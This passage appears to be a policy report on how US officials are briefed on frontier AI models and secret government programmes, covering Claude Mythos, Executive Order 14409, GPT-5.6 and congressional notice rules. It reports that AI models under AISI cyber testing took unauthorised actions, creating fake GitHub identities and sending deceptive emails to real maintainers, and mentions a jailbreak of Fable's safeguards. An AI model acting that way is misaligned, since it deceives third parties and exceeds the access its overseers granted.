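No federal reporting duty is in force, so officials in Washington learn about an unreleased model when its developer briefs them or gives them access. In early 2026 they had no common procedure for either. In June one person told Bloomberg, in a story that NDTV carried, that each AI company was making up its own process, and that it was unclear whom in government to brief, when, in how much detail and how far ahead of a launch to start. This is a single anonymous account, but the events of the spring support it.

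An older channel dates from 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, test their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Officials who defend power plants or run intelligence agencies also did not necessarily learn what the tests found.

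### Who saw Claude Mythos Preview, and when?

Anthropic had to brief a government that was trying to stop using its products. In contract talks, the Pentagon had demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk. In February 2026, Trump told the government to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

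When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it gave access to about 40 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. It named only 12 of them. Press reports and official statements since then show which parts of government learned of the model or received it:

| Who? | What did they get? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | A briefing on the model's capabilities | By April |
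| CAISI | The model, reportedly for testing | By April |
| The National Security Agency (NSA) | The model, for its own use | By April |
| The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | The model | By April |
| Staff of a House of Representatives committee | A classified briefing | 23 April |
| CISA | Full access to the model | Around the second week of June |

None of these accounts dates a government briefing before 24 February, when Anthropic's staff started using the model, so they do not show that any official had a say in the decision to let staff use it.

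CISA is the oddest entry in the table, because it is the main US agency for defending civilian networks. Anthropic told Axios that it had briefed the agency, but two sources said CISA did not have the model, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*. A briefing could warn CISA that hackers might soon find flaws much faster, but the agency needed the model to look for those flaws in the systems it protects. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, though Axios could not establish whether this had slowed its efforts to get access.

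When CISA finally got access to Mythos Preview, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had set no clear parameters for using it, an official said in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Technology leaders at other federal agencies had privately made similar complaints.

The NSA had Mythos much sooner, even though it belongs to the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported this in April, citing two sources. Amodei also discussed government use of Mythos that month with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the Treasury were negotiating access for civilian agencies. No rule set out which agencies should get access first, so an agency's chances of getting it seem to have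 depended on who was negotiating for it.

Through a separate channel, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave House committee staff a classified briefing on their recent models, including the models' implications for critical infrastructure security, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). A committee aide called the briefings "proactive engagement". OpenAI said it had also briefed several House and Senate committees and the White House that week. Staff could share the information with members who had the right clearance, but the briefings came 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

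The White House also tried to influence who else got the model. Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, for a total of around 120 organisations, but the White House opposed this, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Star relayed. Officials had security concerns, but they reportedly also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many companies without hindering the government's own use. The government was therefore judging the expansion partly as a customer. By mid-June Anthropic had nonetheless extended Project Glasswing to more companies and other countries.

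### What did the tests on classified systems find?

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

A US official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account, which The Siasat Daily carried. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, and the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that the model could not necessarily exploit them that quickly.

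A senator told that a model found flaws would ask how quickly the agencies can repair them. If told that it broke in, the senator would also ask what it reached and whether an enemy could have done the same. The most alarming claim about the model reached the public through Warner's brief remark about what General Rudd had told him. Warner may have overstated what Rudd said, or the official may have played it down. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

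### Executive Order 14409, step by step

By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but not to have the power to block its release, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). White House officials had described their early plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before.

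According to the lobbying firm BGR Group, Trump was due to sign a draft executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. The final order allows 30. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* calls the shorter period the most significant change and says industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases. Lennett (2026) noted in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the rest of the order was nearly identical to the draft.

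Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies build a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold.
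3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer work together to choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

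The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a developer gave a model to 20 companies on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government's 30 days would start on 2 August. Many news reports instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

The same wording leaves a gap for internal deployment. A model intended only for the developer's own staff has no release date from which to count the 30 days. The company could still ask whether the model meets the threshold, but the order gives no suggested time for doing so. Even when a release is planned, staff could use the model for months before the window opens.

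The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to deceive its developer, would not be a covered frontier model unless it also met the cyber threshold. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift from AI safety towards security.

Step 3 gives the central judgement to the NSA, which was already using Mythos Preview. On 5 June, Trump signed a separate memorandum that told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA therefore has reason to want a strong model in use as well as to worry about it. But few civilian agencies can match its hacking expertise, which is a good argument for giving it the job.

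The order gives no named role to CAISI, which had years of experience testing these companies' models. NIST's director is only consulted on the design, through the Commerce Secretary. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought a new group was being given CAISI's work. CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations, but it was no longer clear whether it could share its findings with the public.

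### Is the process really voluntary?

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Officials cannot use that section to demand a model or forbid a launch. But departments keep the powers they have under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

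The order does not penalize companies that stay out. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden still expect that these companies could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources or being chosen as trusted partners. They also advise developers to plan launches around a possible 30-day review and to prepare staff for security clearances.

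The Congressional Research Service says the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. It adds that collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers. The order also provides no new money for the work.

### The framework the White House would not publish

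The 60 days ended on 1 August. On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, the White House went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

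It is unclear whether everyone regarded the framework as final. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the companies as reviewing "the current draft" and reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

The order makes the testing process classified but does not say the same of the framework. Asked about this, the official told Axios that unclassified information was not necessarily something to "broadcast" to everyone. Outsiders therefore have the text of the order, brief statements from the White House, and what unnamed people told reporters about the framework:

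| | What the order says | What unnamed people told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk |
| Which version? | Developers can ask about models "under development" | One as close to launch-ready as possible |
| Who is involved? | The NSA director decides which models are covered | A mix of administration officials reviews them |
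| How long? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| What protects the model? | Requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security environments, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

Most of the right-hand column comes from Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Her source said the framework did not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If that is correct, a developer could be unable to tell from the framework whether it applied to its next model.

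The restriction to closed models has the most support. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* summarises a press report in which three people familiar with the meeting said the government would review only closed models. This would exclude open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Developers cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so an early review would be more valuable for these models than for closed ones. Some makers of open models worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

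Reviewers who ask for near-final versions can test the model and safeguards that customers will get. But by then officials have little chance to influence how the developer trains the model.

The leaked line about employees may be the most important one for internal deployment. Nolan took it to mean that a company would have to limit its own staff's use of a model during government review, which no other part of the US process would require. But the phrase, which she quotes from Axios, leaves unclear whose employees are meant. The order calls for protection against insider risk when the government has access, so the limits could equally apply to officials.

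Critics of the secrecy disagreed about what the framework should contain. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through secret, voluntary rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours lighter regulation, feared a "de facto licensing regime" created in secret.

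There is good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason applies less easily to rules on how long a review lasts, which officials take part and whether a company may use its model during the review. Without seeing those rules, Congress cannot easily tell whether a developer or an agency has followed them.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: an order after release

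The government's strongest action came before the framework existed. In early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group of organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that Mythos partly lacks, including a block on cybersecurity tasks.

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to warn that users could jailbreak the models (get around their safeguards). The next evening the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using either model. A member of the House of Lords said in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

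Axios' *“They screwed us”* gives the officials' reasons. One said Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Officials also complained that the company had failed to "honor" the executive order and had at first refused to treat Amazon's finding as a real problem. They had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Sacks said Anthropic had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

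Anthropic disputed most of this. It said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable, and a source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. The source also said Anthropic had cut off the foreign organisation, a global telecom company, without needing a threat. Amodei argued in three phone calls with officials that the bypass did not remove all of the model's guardrails. In public, the company said "a narrow potential jailbreak" should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt new releases.

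More than 100 cybersecurity experts and industry leaders asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders would lose a useful tool while America's adversaries advanced.

The dispute is about how much jailbreak risk is acceptable. It may be impossible to make a model that nobody can jailbreak, in which case a government that required one would stop every launch. If a government accepts some risk, it needs to say how much, and nobody had done so before Anthropic released Fable. The charge that Anthropic had not honoured the executive order is weak for a similar reason. The order was ten days old, and agencies had until August to design the process developers were supposed to follow.

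A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had used both Mythos and Fable to identify risks before their release. If Anthropic's account is correct, the US government had also reviewed Fable closely enough to approve it. The US government's order came after a new finding from another company, which shows that reviewers with early access can miss a problem that later worries them.

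The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations on 26 June, according to a Reuters story in TechCentral. Fable returned later, after weeks of negotiations and further work on its security.

### GPT-5.6: a request before general release

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, which both the company and the administration considered roughly equal to Mythos. Citing security concerns, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release it at first only to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

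Sam Altman told employees about the request on Wednesday 24 June, and OpenAI announced the limited release two days later. It planned to start with 20 partners, who could use the model through Amazon's Bedrock platform. According to Gold, The Information reported on a memo in which Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI argued that restricting access kept the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. It accepted the limits because it thought this was the fastest way to a wider release. Sacks also objected, even though he had defended the restrictions on Anthropic. He warned that the United States would be departing from its strategy for winning the AI race,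 according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

A voluntary request can be hard to refuse when the government has recently shown what else it can do. None of these accounts mentions a legal penalty for refusing this one, but OpenAI had just watched its rival lose two products over a weekend. Some employees feared that OpenAI could be next, and Altman told staff that they needed to work with the administration on its concerns about future models even if the company disagreed.

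In July CNBC reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of early partners would now need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. OpenAI has publicly confirmed that it limited the release at the government's request and shared its partners' details with officials. The stronger claim, that officials approved each customer, depends on Altman's reported memo and CNBC's two unnamed sources.

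GPT-5.6 reached the general public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. The government had therefore delayed wide access without taking a product away from people who already used it. On 21 July, Google said it had also given the government early access to its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

Companies still could not tell who was in charge. The Commerce Department issued the order against Anthropic, and two White House offices made the request to OpenAI. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety rules, accepted that the government should be able to recall dangerous models, but he told CNN the approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

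### American and British testers

CAISI and AISI give governments a steadier way to examine models. When Google, Microsoft and xAI joined CAISI's testing in May 2026, its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated terms, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The tests cover cybersecurity, misuse and wider risks to national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Their scope is broader than the executive order's cyber threshold.

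Britain set up AISI in 2023, and it regularly tests leading models before release. Its access is voluntary too, but Levi and colleagues consider the British arrangement more institutionalised than the American one. A permanent institute can build experience from one model to the next, and there is no need to negotiate each time over which office should examine the model.

The tests also carry risks. Nolan reports that in July 2026, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created fake GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain real software. AISI had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards to see what they could do. It is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

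### The request to let Washington test first

In September Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1, saying that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and could still examine a range of models that represented jumps in capability.

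On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the same official describing this as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

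The request is not public, and no named source has confirmed it. The evidence closest to first-hand is the senior American official's explanation to Politico and a British official's confirmation to Bloomberg, reported in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. De Zoete's letter is on the record, but it shows only that AISI lacked Mythos 5.1, not that Washington was the cause. OpenAI declined to comment.

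The American position has some merit, because a model that can find flaws in government systems is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and AISI could warn them only about capabilities it had seen. The British government replied that "these risks do not stop at national borders". The harm to Britain would also depend on how long the American review took. Executive Order 14409 does not specify whether a foreign testing agency counts as a trusted partner, so AISI cannot tell from the 30-day window when it could expect a model.

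On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again share models with AISI before release. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* adds that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal did not oblige companies to share their models, and AISI has no legal right to demand them.

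## Who is told about governments' own secret programmes?

A private developer can decline to show its models to a government, but the law requires the US government to tell certain members of Congress about its own secret programmes. Which members it tells, and when, depends on the kind of programme. The main rules predate modern AI and do not mention it.

### Notice of covert action

A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Under 50 U.S.C. 3093, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must sign a "finding" before the action starts. This is a written decision that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, officials can record the president's decision when it is made, then turn it into a finding within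 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise something that has already happened.

The president normally reports the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight people: the chair and senior minority member of each committee, and the two parties' leaders in each chamber. The president can add other congressional leaders. The law also allows the president to give no advance notice. The president must then explain the delay and inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the law does not define.

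Congress tightened the eight-leader rule in 2010. The president must now give written reasons for restricting a finding and, within 180 days, either share it with the full committees or give new reasons for restricting it. The other committee members must at least receive a general description of the finding. But a president can renew the restriction every 180 days indefinitely.

These rules would often not cover the development of an AI model. Suppose an intelligence agency secretly trained a model to sift intercepted messages. The law excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, so the agency would not need a finding. It would need one if it later used the model to spread disguised propaganda abroad, but by then the model would already exist. The president must also report significant new undertakings under an old finding. In deciding what is significant, the president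 must consider whether an undertaking expands authority for research and development or costs significant money. Adding a powerful model to an existing operation might qualify, but the president decides whether it does.

For other intelligence work, agencies have a general duty to keep the committees informed, including about significant activities they are planning. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) describes some sensitive notifications as briefings with no written record or notes. Observers called such notifications oral and "often cursory", according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). A legislator who wanted to check months later what officials had said about a model would have to rely on memory.

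### Special access programmes

The US Defense Department can further restrict access to a classified project by making it a special access programme. Under 10 U.S.C. 119, it cannot start such a programme until 30 days after it has notified the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers of Congress, including the Appropriations subcommittees on defence.

The defence secretary can leave information out of the regular reports to these committees if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give it, with a justification, to the chair and senior minority member of each committee or subcommittee, at most 12 people in total. Officials call such a programme "waived". The waiver clause covers only the contents of reports, not the 30-day wait, so a waived programme should not be able to start any sooner.

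Similar rules apply to other secret programmes. PolicyRisk summarises the rules for defence projects under "alternative compensatory control measures", a second way of restricting access. Another part of the U.S. Code covers certain federal bodies outside the defence and intelligence system.

| Type of programme | Who hears about it? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Special access programme | The defence committees | 30 days before it starts |
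| Waived special access programme | The committees' chairs and senior minority members get the withheld details | The law makes no exception to the 30-day wait |
| Defence programme under alternative control measures | The defence committees | 30 days before it starts, or within 10 days afterwards if waiting would cause exceptionally grave harm |
| Secret programme of certain other federal bodies | Congressional leaders | 30 days before it starts, with a briefing before any spending |

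For someone who might want to change an AI project, the 30-day rule is much better timed than notice of covert action, because it applies before the programme starts, when little money may have been spent. But nothing in the section starts a new 30-day period when a contractor replaces the model in an existing programme with a much stronger one.

The committees are less certain to receive later information. The law used to require annual reports on each programme's milestones and costs, but according to a note printed with it, this duty ended on 31 December 2021. A separate provision bars the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the committees' access, but the committees may have to ask for information that the department once had to send.

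### Can anyone who hears about a programme veto it?

The intelligence statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, expressly does not require the committees' approval before an agency starts a significant activity. The special access rule requires the department to give notice and wait, but not to get consent.

A legislator can use the 30 days to question officials, demand documents or object to the president. Congress can also stop a programme by refusing to fund it, because intelligence agencies generally need specific authorisation from Congress for what they spend and cannot spend money on an activity for which Congress has denied funding. But that takes a majority in both chambers. Eight leaders, or 12, would have to persuade hundreds of colleagues to cut off the money without telling them what it was for.

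Legislators briefed on a secret programme may lack the expertise to judge it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, attended a restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the activities. The programme continued. A senator briefed on a secret AI model under the same conditions would have to judge its safety without staff to help interpret the test results.

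Congress has also had trouble securing advance notice. In a 1986 agreement, the director of central intelligence promised to notify the Senate committee before an operation first supplied significant military equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2006). President Reagan had reportedly signed the finding for secret missile transfers to Iran several months earlier. He had told the director not to inform Congress, and the committee learned of the transfers that November, after the press did.

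### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Defense Department also has a public policy on who must approve weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a version from 2012.

Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The department's head of research joins them for the first, and its head of acquisition for the second. Unlike the legislators who receive notice of secret programmes, these officials can refuse approval.

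The reviews do not cover several kinds of work. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not apply to the science and technology phase, including laboratory work and field experiments. A team could therefore train a targeting model and try it in the field before the first review. Some supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks are exempt, as are some non-lethal weapons used against equipment. The directive also excludes cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A secret hacking model, perhaps the closest military equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, would therefore not need either review.

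The deputy defence secretary can also waive a review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole, and pointed to a spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. The policy had been in force for seven years by then. The Pentagon may have built no weapon that needed one. Outsiders cannot check this because officials will not discuss which weapons they have reviewed or plan to review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

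AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days after issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its duration. It must be unclassified, but can have a classified annex. Congress also expanded separate reports on the approval of lethal autonomous weapons to include legal reviews. Because the notice can come up to 30 days after the waiver, troops could already have the weapon when the committees learn that its review was waived.

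In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This claim is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of autonomous weapons, which is based on their ability to act without further human intervention. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which an operator could exercise when launching the weapon, before it picks a target.

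The military's targeting doctrine has moved towards more autonomy too. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 that envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the only public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018. Secrecy about military AI therefore extends beyond programmes that the law allows officials to hide.

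### What Congress's auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, can sometimes find out more about a programme than a committee learns from a briefing. In October 2026 it reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. The GAO surveyed one official from each project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that six of them reported that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their system's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

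Ten officials are too few to represent more than 300 projects, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the survey reached those teams while they could still add monitoring, which might be harder after a review just before fielding. The office that helps teams apply the principles had filled three of its 10 approved posts, so a project team that wanted advice could have trouble getting it.

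The Pentagon is also reorganising around autonomous weapons before Congress has agreed to the new structure. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which officials wrote that the command's mission was already approved. They planned to confer with Congress about the command's legal powers by 31 December. If legislation did not come, they wrote, the secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary".

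The president may create the command alone and notify Congress up to 60 days later, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate would still have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers that Hegseth wants may require a new law. Senators have some control over this plan that they lack over a secret programme, because it is public and depends on approvals only Congress can give.

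### The national security memorandum of June 2026

The memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026 set the current policy for AI across the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden-era memorandum. Besides wider access to frontier models for these agencies' staff, it required the following:

- an updated Directive 3000.09, a policy for governing AI in national security systems, and a classified annex, all within 90 days;
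- standard methods for testing AI systems, and faster procurement from several suppliers, within 120 days;
- contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which a mission depends.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the directive's update as still pending on 24 July, and no revised text appears to have become public since. Until one does, the January 2023 version is the best public guide to who must approve an autonomous weapon, though a revision could change the reviewers or the exemptions.

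The last requirement in the list affects who can stop a system. A company that discovered a dangerous flaw in a model it had supplied could normally restrict or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Under the memorandum, the company should not be able to do this on its own for a military system. The government has good reason for this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon during a war. But the supplier's engineers may understand the model best, and they would have to convince officials before anyone acted.

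The memorandum does not order any report to Congress, though Congress's own reporting laws still apply. Agencies must tell two White House advisers when they exempt a company from contract termination, and they send the testing methods to White House officials for review. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Klare treats the memorandum's demand for rigorous testing as evidence of a more careful administration. EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties. The public text partly supports both views, but the classified annex could strengthen or weaken the safeguards without Klare or EPIC being able to tell.

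### What is not public about classified AI programmes

The public does not know how many classified AI programmes the US government has, what they cost, or whether any agency is training a frontier model of its own. There is also no public list of the autonomous weapons that have passed or skipped senior review. Some special access programmes may depend heavily on AI, but even a programme's name can be secret.

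The public also does not know how many legislators have heard about these programmes, or whether officials told them before the work began. The statutes set out what officials should do, but not whether anyone explained a particular model clearly or whether a legislator objected. Journalists and auditors have revealed some policies on military AI, but not enough to test whether the system of notice works. The government has released enough about two older programmes to show more clearly how secret briefings can go.

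### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt approved a full effort to investigate an atomic bomb in October 1941, and construction of production plants in December 1942. Congress paid for the work through military budgets that did not reveal its purpose. According to Vincent Jones's official Army history, *Manhattan* (1985), War Secretary Henry Stimson and his colleagues briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and a small group of senators that June. By the February briefing, the project had a laboratory at Los Alamos, a working experimental reactor in Tennessee and vast plants under construction there and in Washington state. The officials needed more money, and the House leaders agreed to help get it through Congress without the usual explanation.

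Harry Truman could have learned of the project earlier. As a senator he led an investigation into war spending, and his staff had noticed the plant in Washington state. Stimson told him by telephone on 17 June 1943 that the plant was part of an important secret development. Truman had the authority to investigate, but he accepted this and dropped the inquiry without knowing what the plant was for.

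Harry Truman became president on 12 April 1945. That evening Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, mentioned a powerful new explosive to him without giving details. Stimson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, briefed him fully on 25 April. In his memorandum for the meeting, Stimson predicted that within four months the United States would probably have completed "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history". Groves expected the first uranium bomb around 1 August and wrote that the target had always been Japan. An air unit was already training to drop the bomb.

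Most of the money had already been spent. On 3 March James Byrnes, who directed wartime production, had warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success, and suggested that outside scientists review the project. In August, Truman publicly put the cost at $2 billion and peak construction employment at 125,000.

The briefing came 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima, when nobody had yet tested a bomb. Truman could still have stopped the project, demanded a demonstration, warned Japan or changed the targets. A committee that Stimson set up in May considered some of these choices and on 1 June recommended using the bomb soon, without warning. Truman backed Stimson's decision to spare Kyoto, which the military had favoured as a target. Groves later wrote that Truman's role was one of non-interference, "a decision not to upset the existing plans".

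Truman used his authority most clearly after the second bomb fell on Nagasaki. On 10 August Groves reported that another would be ready to drop in about a week. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, wrote on the report that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Truman could therefore halt the bombing even after the government had spent the money and used two bombs. He still had his legal power despite being briefed late, but the plan he was briefed on would go ahead unless he intervened.

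Like the Manhattan Project, a frontier training run requires a huge early investment with uncertain results, and fear of a rival can make stopping seem reckless. But Stimson could explain the bomb's one purpose in a sentence, while officials briefed on a model during pre-training may not know what it will be able to do. A model in internal use can also already act on real systems, whereas the bomb did nothing until somebody dropped it. Congress funded the Manhattan Project and could in theory have cut off the money, but it has no such control over a company that trains a model with private funds.

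### The CIA detention programme

On 17 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to capture and detain terrorism suspects. The authorisation did not mention interrogation. In August 2002, the agency began using what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, on the detainee Abu Zubaydah.

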